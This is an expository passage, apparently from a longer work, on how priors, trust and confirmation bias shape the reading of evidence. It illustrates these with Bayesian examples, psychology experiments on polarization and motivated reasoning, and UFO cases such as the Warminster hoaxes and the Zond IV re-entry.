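The physicist E. T. Jaynes examined a similar problem in chapter 5 of *Probability Theory* (2003). In a telepathy experiment, a Mrs Stewart made 37,100 guesses, each with a one in five chance of being right. She would have got about 7,420 right by luck, but the experimenters reported 9,410. The probability of doing that well by luck is below 1 in 10¹³⁰, so the likelihood ratio seems large enough to overcome any prior.

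Jaynes was not persuaded that she was telepathic. The result ruled out luck, the obvious explanation, but mistakes or cheating by someone involved could have produced it as easily as telepathy could. These possibilities had hardly seemed worth mentioning before the experiment, but now they had to be considered alongside telepathy.

To see how the competition works, suppose that telepathy has a prior of 1 in a million and that error or deception has a prior of 1 in 100. Suppose also that the reported score is equally probable under either. The data then multiply both by the same factor and leave the ratio between them unchanged:

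telepathy : error = 0.000001 : 0.01 = 1 : 10,000

With luck eliminated, telepathy and error share all the probability. Telepathy ends at 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01 per cent, and error at 99.99 per cent. The evidence has made telepathy a hundred times more probable, but its main effect has been to turn a mild suspicion of experimental error into near certainty.

Now suppose that a second reader has exactly the same prior for telepathy but trusts the experimenters far more, and gives error or deception a prior of only 1 in 100 million:

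telepathy : error = 0.000001 : 0.00000001 = 100 : 1

This reader ends up 99 per cent sure of telepathy. The two readers initially agreed about telepathy, read the same data and made no arithmetic mistakes.

The two readers need evidence that is more probable under one explanation than under the other, such as a repeat of the experiment by a hostile team that keeps its own records. Another 37,000 guesses in the same laboratory would again support both explanations equally, so the readers would still disagree. Suspicion was reasonable in this instance. S. G. Soal, who ran the experiments with Mrs Stewart, had also run a famous series with another subject, and in 1978 the researcher Betty Markwick showed that he had manipulated its records.

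Jaynes's argument applies to a striking UFO report. If Fravor had described an object going twice as fast, his report would have been harder to reconcile with a balloon, but not with a mistaken identification on radar. A former shipmate who has relied on Fravor's judgement for years may consider such mistakes much less likely from the outset than would a stranger who has read about Hendry's witnesses.

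A prior for error as low as 1 in 100 million is hard to defend, because no pilot or radar crew has a record good enough to justify it. But if the stranger puts the chance of error at 1 in 100 and the shipmate puts it at 1 in 10,000, they can start from the same prior of one in a million and end up at 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent respectively, without either having favoured a conclusion.

### When the same evidence moves people in opposite directions

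In the telepathy example, both readers became more confident in telepathy. Often, people who disagree hear the same news and each become more certain of what they already thought, which looks worse. They can't both be right to do this if they agree on the likelihood ratio. But the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that both can be right to do it if the meaning of the evidence depends on a further question and they disagree about the answer.

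Trust in the government is such a question. Suppose AARO announces that the object in a famous video was a balloon. Anna and Ben agree on how probable the announcement would be in each of four situations:

| | The object was ordinary | The object was extraordinary |
|---|---|---|
| AARO is honest | 60% | 5% |
| AARO is covering up | 60% | 90% |

Anna thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that AARO is honest, and Ben thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it is covering up. For simplicity, neither thinks that AARO's honesty depends on what this particular object was. If the object was extraordinary, Anna expects the announcement with a probability of

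0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5%

and Ben expects it with a probability of

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 90% = 81.5%

Both put it at 60 per cent if the object was ordinary. Anna's likelihood ratio is therefore 13.5 ÷ 60, or about 0.23, and Ben's is 81.5 ÷ 60, or about 1.36. If Anna began at 1 per cent, she falls to 0.23 per cent. If Ben began at 50 per cent, he rises to 58 per cent. The announcement should also lower the chance Ben gives AARO of being honest, from 10 per cent to less than 5 per cent, so he will take its next denial even less seriously.

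Jern, Chang and Kemp applied this kind of analysis to earlier studies of polarization and ran their own experiment, in which people's beliefs tended to change in the directions the theory predicted. So an observer who sees two people's beliefs diverge can't infer from that alone that either person is biased. The analysis shows only that Ben's conclusion follows from his distrust, not that the distrust is reasonable. Someone who wants to change his mind would do better to discuss why he suspects a cover-up than to send him another denial.

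### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), defends another habit that looks like bias. People often accept evidence that fits their views after a quick look but examine contrary evidence closely for flaws. Kelly points out that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which alternative explanations a person knows about. Someone who searches for alternatives and finds a good one would be wrong to ignore it.

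A sceptic who spends their time on the Nimitz case might notice that the object at the rendezvous point need not have been the one that vanished, while a believer who spends theirs on AARO's GoFast analysis might notice that the office never established which way the jet was flying. Both points are correct. The two people now have different evidence, and each may be justified in feeling more confident than before.

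It is also sometimes sensible to check surprising results more closely than expected ones, because most surprising results contain a mistake somewhere and nobody has time to check everything. A shopkeeper whose till is usually right to within a pound will check the figures more carefully on a day when it is £400 short.

Anyone who looks hard for flaws in an analysis will usually find some. Suppose a determined critic finds an apparent flaw in 95 per cent of unsound analyses and in 80 per cent of sound ones. Finding a flaw then favours "unsound" by only 95 to 80, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Failing to find one is much stronger evidence, because it favours "sound" by 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. The critic also hasn't searched the evidence for their own side as hard. The believer who spent the weekend looking for flaws in the GoFast analysis doesn't know how many the same effort would have found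 in the Nimitz evidence.

### What would still count as bias

Different priors, levels of trust and histories of scrutiny can explain a lot of disagreement, but they don't excuse everything. Ben can reasonably treat AARO's denial as evidence for an extraordinary object only if he would treat the absence of a denial as evidence against one. On his own figures, the probability that AARO would not announce a balloon is 18.5 per cent if the object was extraordinary and 40 per cent if it was ordinary. If AARO admits that it can't explain the video, he should lower his probability of an extraordinary object from 50 per cent to about 32 per cent. If he takes the denial as proof of a cover-up and would also take the admission as a breakthrough, he is biased whatever his priors are, because opposite outcomes can't both raise the probability.

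The same test applies to Anna. She counts an official finding that an object was a balloon as evidence against the extraordinary hypothesis, so she has to count an official failure to find such an explanation as slight evidence for it. On her figures, that failure should raise the probability she gives the hypothesis from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. If she dismisses it as meaningless, she is counting AARO's work only when it supports her view.

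Changes in how much a person trusts a source are harder to judge. It's reasonable to trust a witness somewhat less after hearing an improbable story, as the telepathy example shows. But someone who calls Navy pilots superb observers when they report a Tic Tac and easily fooled when they report a balloon, or the reverse, needs a reason why one of those mistakes is more common. A sceptic also can't reasonably keep the prior for error at 1 in 100 as independent recordings accumulate. If three ships with separate radars had stored matching tracks of an object crossing 60 miles in a minute, a single misidentified contact would no longer explain the case, and anyone who still offered that explanation would be defending a conclusion they had already reached.

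## How expectation changes the reading of evidence

Psychologists have run separate tests of how confirmation bias affects the way people search for, interpret and remember evidence, mostly using number puzzles and political questions. Some of their results fit the popular idea of the bias much better than others.

### Searching for evidence

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would tell them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they were very confident. A typical student guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, heard that both fitted, and announced the guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right at the first attempt, and 22 announced at least one wrong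 rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the typical mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha defended the students in 1987, though many writers have taken the result of Wason's task as proof that people look only for confirmation. The students used what Klayman and Ha call positive tests, trying cases that ought to fit if their guess was right. A positive test can still refute a guess. If the rule had been "even numbers below 15", a student who tried 20, 22, 24 would have been told no. Positive tests failed in Wason's task because his rule was so broad that every case fitting the typical guess also fitted the rule.

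When looking for something rare, it is usually better to use positive tests, which check the cases expected to be examples of it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 infrared clips show birds, and that an analyst who relies on flicker picks out 100 clips, of which 80 show birds. The analyst has wrongly included 20 clips that don't show birds and missed 20 that do. Checking one of the chosen clips has a 20 in 100 chance of exposing an error, nine times the 20 in 900 chance for one of the other clips.

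The same habit works badly for someone who suspects that UFOs are attracted to nuclear sites, checks only those sites and finds reports near all of them. If people report UFOs nearly everywhere, he would have found as many near shopping centres, but he can't learn this without checking other places. A sceptic who thinks that science fiction causes UFO reports can make the same mistake by asking witnesses what they read without also asking people who have seen nothing.

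### Interpreting evidence

The best-known experiment on interpretation is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979) by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one which found that the death penalty deterred murder and one which found that it did not.

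One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method supported deterrence and which counted against it from student to student, so a preference for one method could not explain a difference between the two sides.

The students first saw a card with only a study's result and rated how far it had changed their views. They then read about the method, criticisms and replies, judged how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, and rated the change in their views again. All the scales ran from −8 to 8. The students then did the same for the other study. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, political scientists who later repeated the experiment, give the average ratings in the appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020).

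| | 24 supporters of the death penalty | 24 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing the study that found deterrence was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the study that found none was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better and more convincing. This alone isn't strong evidence of bias, since people can reasonably distrust a surprising result. The last row is stranger, because both sides said the same two studies had moved them further apart.

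The details and criticisms seem to have changed how the students responded. When supporters had seen only the result of the study that found no deterrence, they reported a shift of 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading how the study was done and what its critics thought, they reported a shift of 0.7 points in favour of it. Opponents reversed in a similar way over the study that found deterrence, from a shift of 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty to one of 0.9 points against it. The students apparently used the criticisms to dismiss the result they doubted.

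### Did anyone's opinion really change?

The students reported how much their views had changed, but nobody compared their opinions at the start and end. Someone who has just found faults in an opposing study might well report feeling surer than before, even if they would still give the same answer on a questionnaire.

Later work suggests the criticism is right. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, found substantial bias in how people rated essays on two controversial issues, and this bias correlated with the changes of opinion people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions before and after has found the two sides moving apart. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence makes some people more extreme, but not often. They also distinguish a neutral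 person forming a moderate opinion from a moderate becoming an extremist.

Guess and Coppock's replication used 118 people recruited online in 2014, of whom 50 supported the death penalty and 68 opposed it. Supporters rated the quality of the study that agreed with them 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, and opponents did the same by 2.8 points. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 3.1 points further against it. The original findings, including the self-reported shifts, replicated very well.

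However, Guess and Coppock think the original design had a more basic fault, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence and there was no comparison group. In the larger experiment that contained the replication, people were randomly assigned to read two studies on the same side, one on each side, or inconclusive studies. Among people who began with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found the opposite lowered it by about as much. People with extreme views also moved towards the evidence on average, though the effect of the studies that found deterrence was too small to distinguish from zero.

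Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, reports something similar for political facts. Participants learned as "cautious Bayesians", changing their beliefs in the right direction but less than Bayes' rule required. So people tend to judge evidence too kindly when it supports their beliefs, but contrary evidence seldom strengthens those beliefs. Someone who calls AARO's GoFast analysis shoddy may still have become slightly less confident that the object was fast.

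### Remembering evidence

In 1979 Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor gave people an account of a week in the life of a woman called Jane, who was outgoing on some occasions and shy on others. Two days later they asked some readers whether Jane would suit a job selling property, and others whether she would suit a job as a librarian. Readers asked about the sales job recalled more of her outgoing behaviour, and those asked about the library job recalled more of her shyness. Each group also thought her well suited to the job it was asked about.

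The readers may not have forgotten anything. Someone wondering whether Jane would make a good librarian may use a positive test, searching their memory for her quiet evenings and stopping after finding a few. The wider evidence on memory is also mixed. In a 1992 review, Charles Stangor and David McMillan found that people often remember surprising facts better than expected ones. People remembered expected facts better mainly in tests where they could guess, because they tend to guess what they expect.

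A guess about what a blurry object is can badly mislead people if they later treat it as a memory of what they saw. People who watch a UFO video rarely record details such as the blur's size in pixels, and are more likely to remember that it looked like a balloon or a craft.

### How a stored guess becomes evidence

In 1999, the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag published a model in which a person receives a series of signals about which of two hypotheses is true. Whenever a signal contradicts the person's current belief, there is a fixed chance that they misread it as agreeing. If that chance is high enough, they can become certain of the wrong hypothesis, however many signals they receive. Rabin and Schrag did not explain why people would misread signals this way.

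*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) models a person who receives both clear and ambiguous signals. The person interprets an ambiguous signal as supporting whatever they currently think more probable, and then remembers only the interpretation.

Suppose a sceptic puts the odds that a series of sightings were balloons at 3 to 1, and a believer puts them at 1 to 3. Both watch three perfectly ambiguous videos, which should leave their odds unchanged. But the sceptic files each video as a probable balloon, with a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of balloons, and the believer files each as 2 to 1 against. Their odds on balloons become:

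sceptic: 3/1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24/1

believer: 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24

The sceptic's confidence in the balloon explanation has risen from 75 to 96 per cent, and the believer's has fallen from 25 to 4 per cent. Neither has learned anything new; their confidence changed because each counted their prior belief again with every video.

Some clear evidence may not correct this. Fryer and colleagues give an example in which hypothesis A is true and each clear signal is twice as likely under the hypothesis it favours as under the other. Of the first eight signals, three clearly favour A, one clearly favours B, three are ambiguous and one is blank. The table gives the odds on A.

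| | Odds at the start | After eight signals, ignoring the ambiguous ones | After eight signals, storing each guess as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who favours A | 3 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 96 to 1 |
| Person who favours B | 1 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 1 to 6 |

The person who favours B should have changed sides, and has instead become more confident of B.

Whether this person ever recovers depends on how much of the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose clear signals favour the truth two times in three, and half of all signals are ambiguous. Out of 100 signals, about 33 will clearly favour the truth and 17 will clearly favour the error. The person files the 50 ambiguous ones under the error too, which makes the count 67 to 33 the wrong way. If only a quarter of the signals are ambiguous, the count is 50 to 50, and below a quarter the truth wins in the long run. In general, a person can remain wrong for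 ever if the ambiguous share is greater than

(*p* − 1/2) ÷ *p*

where *p* is the probability that a clear signal favours the truth. Even above this limit the error is not inevitable, because a lucky run of clear signals can take someone across to the right side, where the ambiguous ones will then keep them.

The order in which people see evidence also matters. A person who starts out nearly undecided and then sees two clear signals for B will interpret all the ambiguous signals that follow as support for B. The same signals in a different order might convince that person of A. Two people who watch the same twenty UFO videos could therefore reach opposite conclusions because one of them happened to start with an obvious balloon.

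A drone operator who has to decide at once whether a blur is a bird should rely on what blurs usually are. Fryer and colleagues prove that guessing this way is close to the best policy for someone who cares mainly about immediate decisions. The operator goes wrong only by logging the blur as "bird" and later counting that entry as another confirmed bird. Writing "unclear, probably a bird" would avoid the problem.

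### An experiment with 608 people

Fryer and colleagues tested the model online with 608 people. Each person stated a belief about whether the death penalty deters murder, read six short summaries of real research, rated what each summary was evidence for, and stated the belief again. They did the same for whether human activity causes rising temperatures. They gave all their answers on scales from −8 to 8. For each topic, the researchers had chosen two summaries that earlier readers found strongly in favour, two strongly against and two in between.

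People interpreted the summaries in the direction of their beliefs, but only slightly. For the unclear climate summary, each extra point of prior belief went with a rating 0.08 points higher, so people at opposite ends of the scale would differ by about 1.3 points. By comparison, the average ratings of the climate summaries for and against human causes were about 9 points apart. The content of a summary mattered far more than the reader's opinion, except when the content gave readers little to judge by.

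In one result that doesn't fit the model, people who agreed with a summary exaggerated it in proportion to the strength of their belief, but those who disagreed showed no significant bias. If this holds up, people may overrate welcome evidence but read unwelcome evidence fairly accurately, which differs somewhat from the usual picture of believers who refuse to see what contradicts them. Fryer and colleagues warn that they may have too little data to establish this.

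More than half of the participants polarized on at least one topic, meaning that their belief ended further from the group's average than it began. This is less impressive than it sounds because the proportion on each topic was 33 per cent, and if a third of people move outwards on each of two unrelated topics, about 56 per cent will do so at least once. Nobody answered the belief questions twice without reading the summaries in between, so it isn't clear how many would have moved outwards anyway. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and those who start near the middle of a scale can hardly move except outwards. The spread of beliefs across the whole group increased for climate change but not for the death penalty.

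### The Warminster hoaxes

All these experiments used written evidence. The closest thing to an experiment on UFO sightings is a series of hoaxes in southern England, run by a small group of young investigators. The group, which included the physicist David Simpson, had at first believed there was probably some truth in the reports.

Simpson and Raine (2001), in *An Account of Experimental UFO Hoaxing*, describe how the group had already fooled itself one night, when members watched up to six coloured lights dance above the Sussex hills for an hour and a half. Their photographs puzzled them, because no frame showed more than two lights, all barely above the horizon. When they returned a week later, they saw car headlights on a distant hill that the weather had hidden before. Simpson and Raine think that without the photographs they would still be telling the story and would reject any suggestion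 that the lights were headlights.

They then tested other people's powers of observation in Warminster, a Wiltshire town that, according to Smithsonian Magazine, had become the centre of British UFO sightings after reports of strange lights and noises. In June 1969 they sent up torch bulbs under a plastic bag of helium, in view of enthusiasts on nearby Cradle Hill. Some watchers described a metallic object with portholes. When a member of the group revealed what the lights were, most people rejected the explanation because, they said, the lights had changed direction against the wind.

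The group designed its next hoax to be harder to deny. At 11 pm on 28 March 1970, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The UFO that wasn't* (1980), Simpson shone a purple spotlight towards about 30 people on Cradle Hill for 5 seconds and, after a pause, for another 25. One confederate sounded a fake magnetic detector. Another appeared to photograph the light and gave the film to a stranger to have it developed. The film already contained pictures of a flying saucer that looked nothing like the purple light, and the hoaxers had left clues in it, such as street lamps missing from one frame.

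The pictures were a success. Charles Bowen, editor of the magazine *Flying Saucer Review*, had kept quiet about Warminster for years because so many of its photographs looked fake. In a 1970 editorial, which *Flying Saucer Review and Arthur Shuttlewood* (2013) reproduces, he welcomed "worthwhile, perhaps significant, pictures of something very unusual", partly because the photographers were not regulars on the hill. The French physicist Pierre Guérin responded with what Rogerson (2012), in *Experimental Hoaxing*, calls wild pseudoscientific speculation. Some witnesses later remembered a red light within the purple one, and others remembered the saucer itself drifting over the town.

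The investigators may have missed the clues for reasons other than confirmation bias. An investigator with no expectations could also overlook a missing street lamp, and most people assume that a stranger with a camera is honest. To separate bias from carelessness, Simpson would have needed to give the same pictures to other investigators, describe them as photographs of something like an experimental aircraft, and see whether they found more of the faults.

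The investigators' response to the clues is better evidence of bias. At a meeting of the British UFO Research Association, Simpson pointed out the anomalies and suggested a hoax. Two leading members replied that the anomalies made the case more likely to be genuine, because a hoaxer would not have made such mistakes. This could be a fair argument only if they would have been more suspicious of flawless pictures, which seems unlikely. One of the two members then asked Simpson's group to investigate the photographs on the association's behalf.

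In the summer of 1972, with a BBC crew expected on the hill, the hoaxers launched two small balloons carrying bulbs and photographic flashes set to go off after about two minutes. The watchers signalled to the lights with torches and motorcycle headlamps. When a flash went off, they took it for a reply and signalled more eagerly, and the second flash seemed to confirm that the lights were answering them. This was a positive test of that idea. If they had stopped signalling, the second flash would have come anyway, and they might have realised that their signals hadn't caused it.

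The hoaxers then confessed on television and repeated the display at the BBC's request. Rex Dutta, a ufologist who had seen the first display, said the second was nothing like it. The weather was worse on the second night, so the lights probably did look different, but Dutta also insisted that no balloon could have flown the complex pattern he had seen the week before.

Most of these details come from the hoaxers, who were sceptics by then and expected the investigators to fail. They don't report how many people quietly dismissed the 1970 photographs. Their 2001 account also gets Allan Hendry's survey of UFO reports wrong in a way that supports their case. Simpson and Raine write that Hendry's unidentified cases had just the same mixture of characteristics as the identified ones, but he explained a noticeably smaller share of the close sightings than of the distant lights.

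### Zond IV

On 3 March 1968, at about 9:45 in the evening, hundreds of Americans between Kentucky and Pennsylvania saw a line of glowing fragments with golden-orange tails cross the sky and break up. Unlike the people on Cradle Hill, they had not gone out to look for UFOs. The US air defence command soon identified the fragments as debris from the launch of Zond IV, a Soviet spacecraft.

William Hartmann, an astronomer, analysed the reports for the University of Colorado's UFO study in *Processes of Perception, Conception, and Reporting*. The Air Force had 78 reports, of which about 30 were detailed enough to analyse. The debris probably came from the spacecraft's rocket, though Hartmann believed that the spacecraft itself might have broken up. The spacecraft was still on its way out to the distance of the Moon, and NASA dates its return to 9 March. The source of the debris makes no difference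 to how the witnesses are judged.

| What the witness described | Reports, out of about 30 |
|---|---|
| No sound | 20 |
| A "formation" | 17 |
| Objects less than 20 miles away | 13 |
| A possible meteor or re-entry | 12 |
| Straight, steady motion | 12 |
| A saucer, cigar or rocket shape | 7 |
| A curved path or a change of direction | 6 |
| Windows | 3 |

One witness described a craft shaped like a fat cigar, made of flat sheets with a "riveted together look" and with square windows lit from inside. Another said the object was a few yards away at treetop height. A third said she had really wanted to see a UFO. She signalled to the object in Morse code with a flashlight and noticed her dog whimpering between two dustbins.

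Hartmann calls the habit of seeing a dark body around separate lights the airship effect. He blames films and television for the saucers that witnesses reported when Zond IV re-entered in 1968, and an earlier case gives him some support. When a similar procession of fireballs crossed Canada in February 1913, decades before anyone talked about flying saucers, witnesses compared it to an airship or a large aeroplane with rows of lights. In both years, people seem to have seen the lights as parts of a machine they had heard of. But seeing lights that move together as one object may be an ordinary feature of vision that has little to do with belief, and nobody knows what most of the 1968 witnesses believed beforehand. The Zond IV reports are therefore much better evidence of how often witnesses make such mistakes than of why they make them.

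Hartmann thought the witness reports, taken together, were still good enough for anyone who knew what a re-entry looked like to identify this one. About a quarter of them pointed clearly to a re-entry, about a quarter were misleading, and the rest had too little detail to decide. He had found roughly the same proportions a few months earlier, when he saw satellite debris over Tucson and collected 15 accounts of it through a local newspaper.

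The two longest unsolicited reports of the re-entry both described a cigar-shaped craft with lighted windows, so an investigator who trusted the fullest accounts would have been misled. People who recognised the re-entry wrote little, and some gave an account only when asked. Hartmann calls this the excitedness effect. It means that a file of detailed UFO reports will contain more errors than the memories of all the witnesses.

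Three reports of windows out of 30 is a rate of 1 in 10. If each detailed report of a re-entry independently has that chance of including windows, the probability of at least one such report among 30 is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

A witness's report of windows is therefore almost no evidence that there were any. If 25 of the 30 witnesses had described windows, their reports would have been very hard to explain without a craft.

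Hartmann applies the lesson to a 1948 case in which two airline pilots, Chiles and Whitted, reported that a wingless, cigar-shaped craft with two rows of bright windows flashed past them. He argues that they may have seen a fireball. At the Zond IV rate, two independent witnesses would both add windows to a fireball about 1 time in 100. But Chiles and Whitted were in the same cockpit and could talk to each other, so the true figure could be closer to 1 in 10. Pilots who correctly report a fireball don't become famous, so even an error this uncommon would eventually produce a famous case like theirs.

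## How wanting a conclusion changes the reasoning

A woman who watched Zond IV break up over the United States said she had really wanted to see a UFO. Her wish may have shaped what she saw, but other witnesses made similar mistakes without mentioning one. Psychologists have argued about cases like hers for decades, because people's wishes and expectations often bias their judgement in the same direction.

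### What a wish can do

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) proposed that someone who wants a particular conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and believes it only if the case seems good enough. The wish affects which memories and rules of thumb come to mind while the person builds the case. The person doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought different ones to mind, and so feels objective.

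In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led extraverted and introverted students to believe that either extraversion or introversion was beneficial. Both groups rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was beneficial, but the extraverts always rated themselves well above the introverts. In a related study, people who had learned that introversion was desirable were quicker to recall times when they had been introverted. Wanting to have a trait seems to have shifted people's opinions of themselves by changing what they remembered, and their real histories limited the size of the shift.

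Vague questions leave more room for motivated reasoning. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on a trait like sensitivity, which they can define to suit themselves, than on a trait with a clear meaning. The tendency shrinks when a researcher supplies a definition. "Anomalous" is similarly vague, so a viewer who hopes that a video shows something anomalous can count a sudden turn, an odd shape or a missing exhaust plume as evidence. To judge whether the object flew faster than 500 mph, the same viewer needs its range, its angular rate and the velocity of the aircraft filming it.

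Kunda contrasts wanting a particular conclusion with wanting an accurate one. People who expect to justify their judgements to others rely less on first impressions and stereotypes, but only if they learn of this requirement before they see the evidence. People who want to be accurate can still go wrong if they don't know the right method. A viewer who has never heard of parallax could watch GoFast twenty times, trying to be fair, and still think that the object was racing over the sea.

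### Waiting for the strip to turn green

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people examine bad news harder than good news. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that the test was for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see whether it would turn green. The psychologists told some participants that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.

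People hoping for green waited about 105 seconds before accepting the result, compared with about 75 seconds for the others. Just over half of those hoping for green also ran an extra check, such as dipping the strip again, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others.

An impartial person might have done the same, although this looks like a clear case of motivated reasoning. For example, 950 out of 1,000 people might be healthy, and a real strip might have a 1 in 10 chance of being slow, so that it is still yellow after a minute when it should have turned green.

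If green means healthy, 145 people will have a yellow strip after a minute: all 50 who have the deficiency and 95 healthy people with slow strips. Two thirds of those strips will still turn, so it makes sense to wait. If green means deficient, 955 people will have a yellow strip, and only 5 of the strips will turn, so those people can stop waiting.

Anyone who expects to be healthy has a reason to wait longer for good news, even if they don't care about the answer. Ditto and Lopez showed that people scrutinize results unequally, but it is harder to establish whether they do so because a result is unwelcome or because it is surprising. Most research on motivated reasoning has the same difficulty.

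### The protest that changed its cause

*They Saw a Protest* (2012), by Yale law professor Dan Kahan with Hoffman and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a dispute about a UFO video. According to Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, 200 American adults watched a film of a demonstration and acted as jurors in a case against the police, who had broken it up. The protesters denied police claims that they had threatened bystanders and blocked the way into a building.

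Researchers made two short films from 90 minutes of footage of people demonstrating against the Westboro Church, a group that preaches hatred of gay people. Half the jurors thought they were watching a protest against abortion outside a clinic, and the other half thought it was a protest outside a military recruitment centre against the policy that excluded openly gay people from the armed forces. The two films were identical except for edits that changed the cause, according to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The Cultural Cognition Project says a trial run with judges and lawyers confirmed that viewers would believe either story.

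A questionnaire sorted the jurors by whether they preferred a hierarchical or an egalitarian society, and whether they preferred an individualist or a communitarian one. The table gives the share of each group who said the protesters were blocking pedestrians.

| Jurors' outlook | Told it was an anti-abortion protest | Told it was a protest against the military's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
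| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |

When the protesters' cause changed, every group's answer shifted by more than 20 percentage points, and each group reported less blocking by protesters it was likely to agree with. The 200 people were split across eight combinations, so each percentage rests on only about 25 jurors and the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain. But all four shifts were in the predicted directions and two were above 30 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

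It is less clear that sympathy caused them. An egalitarian juror may remember news reports of activists blockading abortion clinics, and may never have heard of anyone blockading a recruitment centre. The protesters' stated cause would then change what the juror expected to see as well as whom the juror wanted to win. Two people could also agree that a pedestrian had to step round a protester but disagree about whether that counts as "blocking".

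In *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021) asked about events that depend less on how terms are defined. They showed people the same 87 seconds of footage from a Women's March. Trump supporters recalled more broken windows, fires and similar events than other viewers did, and many of these events had not occurred. Again, the errors could have come from expecting a violent protest rather than wanting to see one. The study also used only one protest, which Trump supporters were more likely to dislike. Other research suggests that Trump supporters aren't unusual. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* found liberals and conservatives similarly motivated to deny science that conflicts with their attitudes.

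### The police chase

In 2001 Timothy Scott, a police officer in Georgia, ended a high-speed chase by ramming the car of Victor Harris, who had been speeding and refused to stop. The crash left Harris paralysed. He sued, and in *Scott v. Harris* (2007) the Supreme Court ruled against him by eight votes to one. The majority thought no reasonable juror who saw the police video could accept Harris's version of events, and put the video online for people to judge for themselves. The dissenting judge watched the same video and thought it supported Harris.

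Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes are You Going to Believe?*, showed the video to about 1,350 Americans. On the main question, 74 per cent agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ramming the car. The average answers of different groups, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), were:

| | Harris put the public at great risk of death | The chase wasn't worth the danger | Ramming the car was justified |
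|---|---|---|---|
| White respondents | 5.03 | 3.04 | 4.55 |
| Black respondents | 4.42 | 3.87 | 3.51 |
| Republicans | 5.14 | 2.70 | 4.82 |
| Democrats | 4.85 | 3.55 | 4.07 |
| Hierarchs | 5.05 | 2.84 | 4.73 |
| Egalitarians | 4.90 | 3.52 | 4.14 |

The groups disagreed least about how dangerous the driving was, the question the video was most useful for answering. Hierarchs and egalitarians were only 0.15 points apart on that question, but 0.68 points apart on whether the chase was worth the danger, which depends partly on how much a person values catching someone who defies the police.

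The differences are larger when characteristics are combined. A statistical model predicts that 87 per cent of people like "Ron", a rich, very conservative white man from the West, would find the ramming justified, compared with only about 35 per cent of people like "Linda", a liberal black woman from the Northeast on a modest salary. Ron and Linda are deliberately extreme types. Across the whole sample, all the measured characteristics together accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in answers to that question.

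Kahan and his co-authors attribute the pattern to people's loyalty to their groups. But they didn't vary anything in this study, and they accept that experience also affects how people understand an event. A viewer whose relatives have had bad encounters with the police has different evidence about how officers behave, and may judge the ramming more harshly without wanting to reach that conclusion.

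A more recent poll also varied whether people saw video of the event. On 7 January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video* (2026) reports that the Trump administration and some Democrats drew opposite conclusions from bystander video. YouGov's *How watching video of the Minneapolis ICE shooting affects Americans' polarized views* (2026) describes a survey that offered a random half of respondents two short videos of the shooting before asking about it. Among Republicans, 24 per cent of those who watched said the shooting wasn't justified, compared with 16 per cent of those who weren't offered the videos. Among Democrats, 47 per cent of those who watched said Good had not followed the agents' orders, compared with 27 per cent of those who weren't offered the videos.

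Watching the videos therefore seems to have moved some people on each side towards a conclusion they probably didn't want. The comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out the tenth of people who declined to watch, and because most respondents had already seen some footage. The parties also still disagreed widely. In the whole sample, 53 per cent of Republicans and 3 per cent of Democrats thought Good had been trying to run over an agent.

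### Motive or prior?

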